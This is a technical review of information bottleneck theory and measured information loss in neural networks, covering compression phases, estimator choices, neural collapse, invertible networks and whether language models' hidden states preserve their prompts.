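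With both activation functions, the output layer went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones stayed close to their maximum. With ReLU, no hidden layer had a compression phase, as in the experiments of Saxe and colleagues. The tanh result showed that compression in the last layers need not be an artefact of binning, because activations that cluster tightly enough merge when the network's own precision is limited.

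How much merges depends on that precision. At the standard 32 bits, almost no information disappeared between layers. At 4 bits, or 16 levels, the charts looked much like the binned ones from 2017, but the networks fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning ignores information vital to the network. If so, one cannot assume that details smaller than a bin are unused.

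They also tested ReLU networks on MNIST. One that passed each image through layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons showed small compression phases in its hidden layers, so ReLU did not rule out compression even in their own experiments. That network reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers stayed at the maximum measurable information throughout training.

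*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) questions measurements of this last kind. The MNIST images are a sample from a much larger population of possible digits, and a layer of eight neurons with 8 bits each has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ images. With too few images, nearly every image has its own pattern, and the estimate stays at log₂ N for N images, whatever the true value is. The objection does not apply to the 12-bit task, because its 4,096 inputs are the entire population.

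### Does compression go with accuracy in binary networks?

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. They estimated information mainly in layers of up to ten neurons, which are small enough to measure with 10,000 images. The tasks were the 2017 problem, MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures), and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

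A large majority of the experiments showed compression, with information at the end of training at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer could have held 10 bits but ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, about what one pattern per digit would require. That is close to the ideal summary in information bottleneck theory, and the network was 96.8% accurate.

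However, the timing did not match the 2017 account. That network did most of its compression in the first hundred of 3,000 epochs. In all the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, information was highest in the first epoch, with no initial rise. They suggest that this is because small random weights produce varied patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, whereas in a tanh network they produce activations near zero, which fall into the same few bins. If so, the early rise in the 2017 charts would partly reflect activations spreading out from zero.

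To test whether compression is linked to generalisation, they compared networks of the same design that had different starting weights and different strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each of 19 combinations of task, design and layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the information left in the layer and validation accuracy. The correlations would be negative if compression helped. Four were clearly negative, 12 were clearly positive and three were too weak to classify as either. The correlations ranged from −0.76, on MNIST, to 0.86, on FashionMNIST.

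Their explanation is that I(X;T) falls whether a layer drops irrelevant detail or information the task needs. The latter happens when heavy weight decay leaves a network unable to fit the data. The correlations show that a low I(X;T) is a poor guide to how well a network will do on new data, but they cannot show that compression harms accuracy, because they mix its effect with that of weight decay.

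### How the verdict varied with the estimator

Geiger's review tabulates 20 studies or groups of studies up to 2020. Six observed compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Nine of the 20 addressed whether compression causes generalisation. Two supported the claim, six opposed it and one gave evidence both ways. On the 2017 dataset alone, binning showed compression in a tanh network, while an exact calculation showed none in a network with random neurons. On MNIST, one study of tanh and ReLU networks found compression with a refined form of binning, and another found none with a kernel density estimator. The networks and training methods also differed, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the estimator.

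The early ReLU experiments used a single bin range for the whole of training, so almost every activation in some layers and epochs fell into the lowest bin. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) instead set new bin edges for each layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. Scaling up a whole layer's activations therefore doesn't change the estimate. A kernel estimator whose noise grew with the activations gave similar results.

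With these methods, some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information, and some did neither, depending on their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 starts, the curve was nearly flat. Several other functions that do not saturate at both ends and ReLU networks with a penalty on large weights did compress on average, which refutes the strong claim that compression requires saturation. However, the adaptive bins detect activations crowding together relative to the layer's current spread, so they still measure how the activations are arranged. Chelombiev and colleagues also found that compression correlated with accuracy only in the output layer.

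A kernel method made it possible to study much larger networks. In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019) applied it to VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They took 100 images at a time and scored the similarity of each pair of activations as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ is a chosen width. They calculated an entropy from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. This entropy is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits if all 100 activations are completely dissimilar, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits if they form ten equal groups, identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups.

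This quantity responds to clustering by construction, and Wickstrøm and colleagues made it more responsive by choosing σ for each hidden layer so that the similarities matched the class labels as closely as possible. Late in training, it fell in several layers when they used the training images, but only in the output layer when they used test images. In a smaller MNIST network, stopping soon after validation accuracy levelled off, a common precaution against overfitting, often ended training before the compression phase. They suggest that compression may be related to overfitting, which is roughly the reverse of the original theory. However, the VGG16 results average only two training runs.

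Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, measured ordinary mutual information in a noisy network. This is very hard to estimate for images with hundreds of pixels, so they first reduced each MNIST image, and each layer's activations, to four numbers. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. Mutual information had several short rises and falls, and how many there were seemed to vary from layer to layer. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the loss, so the network was still fitting the data when it happened. The reduction to four numbers is a serious limitation, since Butakov and colleagues prove that such a step can discard any amount of the information being measured.

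### Where the two sides now stand

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021), the doctoral thesis of one of the theory's original proponents, still describes training as a fast fitting phase followed by a slow compression phase. But it also calls estimating mutual information in high dimensions one of the most difficult problems in applying the theory, and it devotes a chapter to infinitely wide networks, for which Shwartz-Ziv and Alex Alemi could calculate or bound the quantities. Geiger lists that study as finding no compression and as evidence against a link between compression and generalisation, whereas Shwartz-Ziv writes that compression of the input contributed to generalisation in those networks.

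Both camps can agree that training often draws the activations for same-class inputs together, especially in the last layers, and that the binned curves of 2017 recorded this. They can also agree that the clustering destroys information only where noise, rounding or an activation function such as ReLU makes different inputs indistinguishable. In a tanh network at ordinary precision, the differences inside a cluster mostly remain as very small numbers, like the B in A + 0.01B. Geiger concludes that a layer doesn't need to be a minimal summary of its input for the network to classify well. He would still use the information plane to show how activations move during training, as long as its users know what their estimator responds to.

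## Do networks drop input features that their task does not need?

A layer can lose information about one feature of its input while its total information about the input goes up. Saxe and colleagues built an example of this in the last experiment of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reused their linear teacher and student networks but set the teacher's weights on 70 of the 100 inputs to zero, so only the other 30 affected the correct answer.

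As the student trained, its hidden layer gained information about the 30 relevant inputs and about the input as a whole. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but a chart of total information would not have shown this fall. The fall happened while the student was still fitting the relevant inputs, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described compression as a separate phase after fitting.

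A single hidden neuron is enough to see how the two quantities can move in opposite directions. Let T = ax + vz + noise, where x is a relevant input, z is an irrelevant one, and x, z and the noise are independent with variance 1 and normal distributions. Then

I(T; x, z) = ½ log₂(1 + a² + v²)

I(T; z) = ½ log₂(1 + v²/(1 + a²))

If training raises a from 0.5 to 3 and lowers v from 0.5 to 0.1, total information rises from 0.29 to 1.66 bits, while information about z falls from 0.13 bits to less than 0.001. Most of that fall would happen even if v stayed at 0.5, because the stronger relevant signal masks z. As in the other linear experiments, the noise existed only in the calculation, so the student had not necessarily erased anything.

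This task favored shrinking v because the student had to match a number, so any trace of an irrelevant input in its output counted as an error. Training a classifier penalizes irrelevant inputs less, because they can enter the final sum without changing the answer, like B in the toy sum A + 0.3B.

### Shape, texture and colour before and after training

Even an image classifier with random weights preserves a good deal of information about a picture, so being able to read a feature from a trained classifier means little without comparing it to an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made this comparison on two sets of artificial images. In one set, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so an H built from small Es had the shape H and the texture E. The other set combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours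 in every possible way.

Researchers trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one feature while the others varied independently of it. They then froze each network and trained linear probes to read every feature from its upper layers.

In an untrained AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified the large letter and the small letter each with more than 60% accuracy, against 4.3% by chance, and identified colour perfectly. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy for letters was about 25%. Training a network to classify one feature raised probe accuracy for that feature, unless it was already perfect. Accuracy for the other features fell but stayed above chance.

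Unneeded features were hardest to decode from AlexNet's last layers. This was also true before training, so some of the loss in later layers comes from the architecture. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks can be attributed to training.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that the task could have used. When shape and colour always went together, so that either was enough to give the right answer, AlexNet favoured colour. Shape became harder to read from two of its layers than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. When shape and texture went together, the network favoured shape. In both cases, it favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training.

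A further experiment used 32-bit strings instead of images. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. In the other 16, the difficult feature was whether two particular bits differed (XOR), and extracting it requires at least one hidden layer. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied mainly on the easy feature once that one matched the label 80% of the time.

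Probes could reliably read the difficult feature, an XOR of input bits, only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes, with a hidden layer of 64 neurons and more training data, did little better than linear ones. Even when the XOR feature was useless for the task, a probe could still recover an individual input bit about 80% of the time, so the network had kept much of the input information without computing the XOR. Probes could not read the XOR feature from the untrained network either, so its absence from a network that relied on the easy feature does not mean that training had removed it.

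### Information that rises and then falls

A network may also learn a feature that its task does not need and lose it later. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten numbered classes. The network had to output only whether the class number was odd or even, which carries 1 bit, whereas the exact class carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

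Kleinman and colleagues measured usable information in the last layer with a small nonlinear decoder. Early in training, the decoder could extract more and more information about the exact class, although the training labels were only odd or even. Around epoch 100 this information fell, and by the end the decoder could extract nothing about the class beyond whether it was odd or even. They see this rise and fall as the sequence that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed, measured in a modern network without binning.

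The fall happened with batches of 128 images or fewer but not with larger ones, and with initial learning rates (the step size η) of 0.05 or more but not with 0.01. At 0.01 the network kept the extra information and reached a validation accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 96.8% at 0.05, so keeping it reduced accuracy little, if at all. On CIFAR-100, where the network had to name one of 20 groups of related classes, information about the exact class did not visibly rise and then fall, though the final layer again held little information beyond the group.

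Kleinman and colleagues attribute the loss of information to the noise of small batches and large steps. Weight decay could also have contributed, because it shrinks any weight unless the gradient of the training loss counteracts it. With their settings, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to roughly 0.15% of its starting size over a long run at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to about half at 0.01. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because halving the learning rate weakens it as much as doubling the batch size does, yet the information fell only when the learning rate was halved.

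A simpler task made it possible to test whether a network's history matters. The input gave the main colour of a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target, and the network had to choose the target that matched the board. It needed the board's colour to work out the direction, left or right, but not afterwards. In a small ReLU network with random starting weights, the last layer ended with 1 bit of usable information about direction and roughly zero bits about colour.

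In a further experiment, networks learned to report the colour for 20 epochs before switching to direction. Information about colour fell after the switch but stayed well above zero, and the networks did worse on new examples. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, training first on the exact classes for 20 epochs raised later accuracy on the 20 groups from 83.5% to 85.6%. Early training on detail that the final task does not need can therefore help or hurt, but the checkerboard networks show that training on a new task does not reliably remove information that the old task required.

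### Finer classes inside a collapsed class

Clustering in the last layer can go much further than the 2017 experiments showed. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. Across seven datasets and three families of network, the last-layer activations for each class converged towards the class average. The class averages also moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. With ten classes, every pair ends up about 96° apart, the largest angle that all the pairs can have at once.

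A last layer that shows neural collapse can still hold information besides the label, because researchers measure collapse as a ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them. The toy layer A + 0.01B has a ratio of 1 to 10,000, which looks like almost complete collapse, but B is still fully recoverable from it. The measurements also used training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that activations for test images did not collapse in the same way, though another group has reported that they do.

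Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for structure in the small differences that remain. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters, as expected. But within each cluster, activations for images of the same original class stayed closer together than those for images of different classes, even after 1,000 epochs.

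To find out how much information about the original classes the network had kept, they projected each cluster into two dimensions and split it in two without using labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the network's activations which half an image belonged to. After they matched the halves to class names, the classifier identified the original class of more than 93% of test images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

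Yang and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Kleinman and colleagues, who used the same network design and the same photographs but found nothing left beyond the coarse label. Decoder power doesn't explain the discrepancy, because even a linear probe trained on the true classes succeeded on Yang and colleagues' network. The training differed, with two classes per label instead of five and a different learning-rate schedule. Kleinman and colleagues' decoder also had strong safeguards against overfitting and was trained on only 7,500 examples, so it may have missed very small differences. Neither group tried its decoder on the other's network.

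Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Its strength varied with the learning rate, the weight decay and how much the merged classes had in common. In a network trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles blended with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs blended with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the same classes at random, the classes were much further apart.

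*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why related classes might blend. It analyses a network trained on images that contain one feature common to the whole class and others specific to each subclass. The common feature appears in more of the training images, so the neurons that detect it grow faster, and by the end of training the network "almost cannot detect subclass features". Aeroplanes and dogs have no obvious common feature, so a network trained to give them the same label must learn to recognise both. Training then puts little pressure on it to make their activations identical.

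### A classifier that runs backwards

Whether networks need to discard anything before their final step is a separate question, and a working example is enough to answer it. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that cannot lose information until its last few operations. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = y

y′ = x + F(y)

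where F is a small network. (The full design also rearranges the numbers in y, which is easy to reverse.) To undo the block, one reads y from x′, computes F(y) again and subtracts it from y′. F itself does not have to be invertible. If F squares its input and the halves are 3 and 5, the outputs are 5 and 28, and 28 − 5² gives back the 3, even though squaring alone would lose the sign of a number.

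Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of their invertible network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The larger version, with 181 million weights, misclassified 24.7% of validation images, the same as an ordinary ResNet with 26 million weights. The smaller version, with 29 million weights, misclassified 26.7%. Running the smaller version backwards from its last convolutional layer reproduced the images with an average relative error of about 3 in a million.

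So a network can match the accuracy of a standard classifier without discarding information before its final averaging and classification steps. This does not show that ordinary networks keep everything, because most use operations that this design leaves out. To make their networks invertible, Jacobsen and colleagues also had to accept either extra weights or slightly lower accuracy.

Some of the preserved information was harder to recover than the rest. For a typical image, 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions in which the image could change accounted for 97% of the network's local response (measured as squared singular values). Changes in the other directions had very little effect on the last layer, and reconstruction worked because the exact inverse was available. The classes became easier to separate with depth, much as in an ordinary ResNet. Good classification seems to require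 irrelevant variation to become small relative to the differences between classes, which can happen without discarding any of it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Researchers can test whether a feature that a network neglects is still usable by training a new final layer for the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using networks that had learned shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training images show the bird against a matching background of water or land. A network can therefore do well by relying mostly on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds shown against land.

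They kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new linear last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not work. The table gives accuracy before and after, both on average and for the group of examples with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
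| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The earlier layers must already have represented the neglected features in a form that a linear step could use. But these networks were pretrained on large general datasets, so they may have learned the features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights, on images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify.

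When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit at the top and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched test images. A new linear classifier could still identify the bottom half accurately when it showed other digits or clothes. It could not identify photographs of cars and trucks there unless training had included a few mismatched images.

Kirichenko and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Hermann and Lampinen, although their paper's introduction presents them as contrary. Hermann and Lampinen measured whether a redundant feature became harder to read than it had been in an untrained network, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured whether enough of it remained to give correct answers. A feature can become harder to read and still be good enough for that. Both groups also found their clearest losses where an easier feature predicted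 the label perfectly.

There are limits to what a new last layer can recover. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

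### How much each layer loses

None of these experiments gives the size of the loss from one layer to the next. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured it in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer reads its input in small patches. They took patches from 40,000 images at each layer, computed the layer's output for each patch and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. Their score for new patches was

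R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. Among layers that read more than one position at a time, the score dropped with depth in seven of the nine networks, starting near 1.0 and ending somewhere from 0.1 to 0.4. It ended at 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

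Layer size explains much of this. A layer with 128 output channels that reads patches of 1,152 numbers can pass on at most 128 independent linear combinations of them, so the score depends on how many directions the patches actually vary in. Of the four ResNet50 layers with these dimensions, three scored between 0.38 and 0.52. The fourth, whose patches varied in only about half as many directions, scored 0.85. Across the networks, the number of directions relative to the number of output channels predicted the score more consistently than depth did.

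Spiridonov and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of the architecture by giving the layer under study random weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They did this for the nine networks and for four more trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, the effect of the trained weights on the score ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The effect was negative in 10 of the 13 networks, but in three of those it was less than 0.01 in size, which is within the margin they allow for the choice of decoder. In ResNet50 it was −0.003, so random weights of the same shape lost practically as much as trained ones.

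Larger increases and decreases can partly cancel out in the averages. In SqueezeNet, training raised the score by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in the layers that take input from several positions.

This comparison also differs from Hermann and Lampinen's, in which the whole network was random. Randomising one layer cannot show what the trained layers before it have already removed. The last layer of a VGG16 scored 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. The average gap between the two networks was almost the same when the layer under study had random weights, so the gap seems to come from the layer's input. In a network trained to sort images into ten classes, that input may vary in few directions, which makes it easy to reconstruct. A high score deep in a network can therefore mean that little information was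 left for the layer to discard.

The low linear scores are lower bounds on the information the layers retain, since wider, nonlinear decoders recovered more from the crowded layers. In networks such as ResNet, connections that skip over layers carry part of the input past them, so later layers may still receive what one layer fails to pass on.

### What pushes a feature out

Gradient descent does not change a weight that has no effect on the loss, so a harmless feature should survive until weight decay removes it. But features often share neurons, and an unneeded feature can then interfere with the outputs that the task needs. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They found that when the loss left out one feature's output, training the other outputs could still weaken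 that feature's contribution. Their theoretical analysis attributes this to interference between the feature and the outputs still being trained.

They also examined what information about the target remained after its output neuron stopped responding. When the compressed representation was held fixed during training, restoring a single bias (a constant that a layer adds) partly restored detection of the target, because the signal had been just below the level at which the output neuron responds. This worked less well when training had also changed the representation, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of the target in it.

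Interference made the 70 useless inputs fade while the student was still learning, since each one added error to its output. A useful feature, such as shape when colour already gives the answer, is instead neglected because the easier feature removes most of the error and leaves little gradient to strengthen the other. In both cases, the information was usually only partly lost, and how much seemed lost depended on the decoder. The bird classifiers that relied on the background made poor use of the bird, but a new linear layer on the same activations identified it more than 90% of the time. In a few cases, nonlinear decoders failed too. They could not recover the XOR feature from networks that relied on the easy one, though those networks had probably never computed it. Kleinman and colleagues' decoders recovered nothing about the exact class beyond whether it was odd or even, and almost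 nothing about colour from the last layer of the small checkerboard network that started from random weights.

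## Do language models keep all of the prompt?

An image classifier needs little of a picture to choose a label, but a language model predicts text one piece at a time, and almost any word of the prompt could matter for some later prediction. Two recent papers seem to disagree about how much of the prompt models keep. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that language models almost never give two different prompts the same activations. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) reports that models lose information about their input as they train.

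Both papers study decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Every layer updates the list at each position. A step called attention brings in a weighted mix of information, only from earlier positions and not later ones. The list at one position in one layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the only position with access to the whole prompt.

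### Why two prompts almost never collide

The theorem applies to a transformer with a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length and smooth components. The transformer starts with weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and trains for any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the map from prompts to last-token states is then injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different states.

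The proof resembles the earlier argument that a tanh network keeps all 12 bits of its input. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; w) be the last-token state when the weights are w, and let

h(w) = ‖r(s; w) − r(s′; w)‖²

be the squared distance between the two states. The prompts collide wherever h(w) = 0. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near any point, and so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

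To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, they choose weights that make the last state depend only on the last token and its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head (a unit that carries out the attention step) to copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Because the number of pairs of prompts up to the length limit is finite, no two prompts collide under random starting weights, as with the tanh network.

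Training has zero probability of pushing the weights onto this set, and so of causing a collision, in any finite number of steps. Each gradient descent step is a smooth map from old weights to new ones, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it cannot flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none.

Someone can still build in a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical starting numbers. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, or any rounding. In practice, training usually departs from the idealised version. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to the last-token state in every layer, but notes that the proof doesn't cover gradient clipping (capping the size of an update) or low-precision updates.

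The theorem is also easy to overinterpret. *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post that borrows the paper's title, calls that title misleading or deliberately provocative. The theorem concerns the map from prompts to hidden states. The map from prompts to replies is not injective, since many different questions have the answer "Paris". Because the theorem covers models with random weights as well as trained ones, it cannot show what training does to the prompt.

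### Collision tests and rounding

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of about 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last.

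In a second test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. For a vocabulary the size of that in Google's Gemma 3, this total matches the number of pairs that share a prompt and differ only in the added token. If those were the pairs compared, the test gives little evidence about whether a difference near the start of a long prompt survives to the end.

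On a real computer, the theorem cannot hold for every possible prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers operate on a finite number of bits. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states, so some of these prompts must produce the same state. Nearly all possible prompts of this length are gibberish, so this does not mean that two real documents will produce the same state.

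Ordinary-looking prompts can still produce states too close together for the model to treat them differently. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that certain different inputs give last-token states that are arbitrarily close. For example, if an attention step averages one 0 and 100 ones, the result is 0.9901, and with 101 ones it is 0.9902. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 0.9883, so the next layer receives the same number. Barbero and colleagues link this loss of distinction to errors in counting and copying. Their result is compatible with injectivity, which requires only that different prompts give different states in exact arithmetic.

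To find out how much rounding real prompts could withstand, von Strauss rounded the stored last-token states of several Llama and Qwen models, using prompts from 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at the models' usual 16 bits or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. This fits a bound that von Strauss proves: rounding to multiples of δ cannot merge two states if

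δ < m/√d

where m is the smallest distance between any two states and d is the number of activations in each. The 4-bit test was harsh because the largest activation in a layer set the step size for all the others.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, whose activations can still differ by small amounts. Rounding the activations removes those differences.

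### How much text researchers can recover

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials, and SIPIT can use gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

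SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

These successes do not show that the last state contains the prompt in readable form. If each state held information only about its own token, SIPIT would still recover every token from the full set of states, but the last state would reveal only the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single state to future work.

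In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also used the states at all positions but searched differently. For each position, they adjusted a list of numbers until GPT-2 Small produced nearly the right state, then looked for the nearest real tokens. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, this recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered them all exactly and was at least 27 times faster.

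Most of the failures in the smaller search therefore happened even though the information was there. Słowikowski and Majewski could detect these failures without seeing the prompt, because feeding a wrong token back through the model left a much larger error than feeding in the right one. They report that common words such as "the" and "and" failed most, and attribute this to crowding among the starting lists of numbers for those words. But they give the number of failures rather than the failure rate, and common words would have the most failures even if every word were equally hard to recover.

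Recovering the text from a single state is far less successful. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several models and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the last layer's state at the last token. The table gives the percentage of tokens that network recovered correctly.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
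| Llama 3.1 1B | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

At 512 tokens these scores are close to the 4.7% that Badger got from a small transformer with random weights. Training that transformer to predict the next token raised its score only to 5.0%. A decoder can probably get a few per cent right just by guessing common words.

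The size of the state does not explain the poor recovery. When Badger trained the same kind of small transformer to reproduce its input, the decoder recovered 95% of tokens from a single state when the input was 256 tokens long and 43% when it was 512. Badger attributes the poor recovery to next-token training. Predicting the next token usually requires only a handful of earlier ones, so this training does little to make a model pack the whole text into one state. Attention can also go back to the states at earlier positions, so one state does not have to hold everything.

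The results for single states are minimum estimates, because a better decoder might recover more. When Badger froze the 43% network and trained a new decoder for it, the score fell to 34%, so the method misses some readable information. Recovery also depends on the type of text. For BERT at 16 tokens, it was 40% on general web pages and 72% on mathematical ones.

Badger separates three meanings of "invertible". Transformers are not invertible over all conceivable inputs, but they almost certainly are over a finite collection of texts, since each text has its own state. The third meaning is that someone can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computing, which Badger limits to about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The last-token state is mostly not invertible in this sense.

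Someone who has the hidden states at every position can recover the prompt much better, which matters for services that store or transmit those states. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such services should protect hidden states as they would the user's text. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights do not count as personal data. That opinion concerned the information training leaves in the weights, whereas SIPIT recovers a prompt from hidden states.

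### Training as lossy compression

Conklin and colleagues studied how the information in hidden states changes during training. Binning every activation, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, would take too much memory in a large model, so they used a softer method. They scaled each state to length 1, which leaves only its direction, and measured how closely it pointed towards each of 100 random directions. They then used the softmax formula to turn these 100 scores into probabilities, with most of the weight on the closest directions.

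They averaged these probabilities over all the states in a layer and calculated the entropy of the result, H(T), divided by log 100 so that the maximum is 1. They then did the same for each group of states that shared an input label x, and estimated the mutual information as

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|X = x)

Finally, they averaged over the layers.

Ideally, the label would be all the text up to that point, but most long passages occur only once, so few states would share a label. Conklin and colleagues therefore labelled each state by its own token, alone or together with the one, two or three tokens before it. To estimate the information about the output, I(T;Y), they labelled it by the same number of tokens after it. Their main sample was 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

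Suppose the measure uses two directions and there are two equally common tokens. States for the first token have average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and states for the second have 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy within each group is 0.47 bits, so the estimate of I(X;T) is 0.53 bits. If training moves the averages to 0.6 and 0.4 for one token and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, the estimate drops to 0.03 bits. But if every state for a token has that token's average probabilities, someone who measures them precisely can still identify the token without error.

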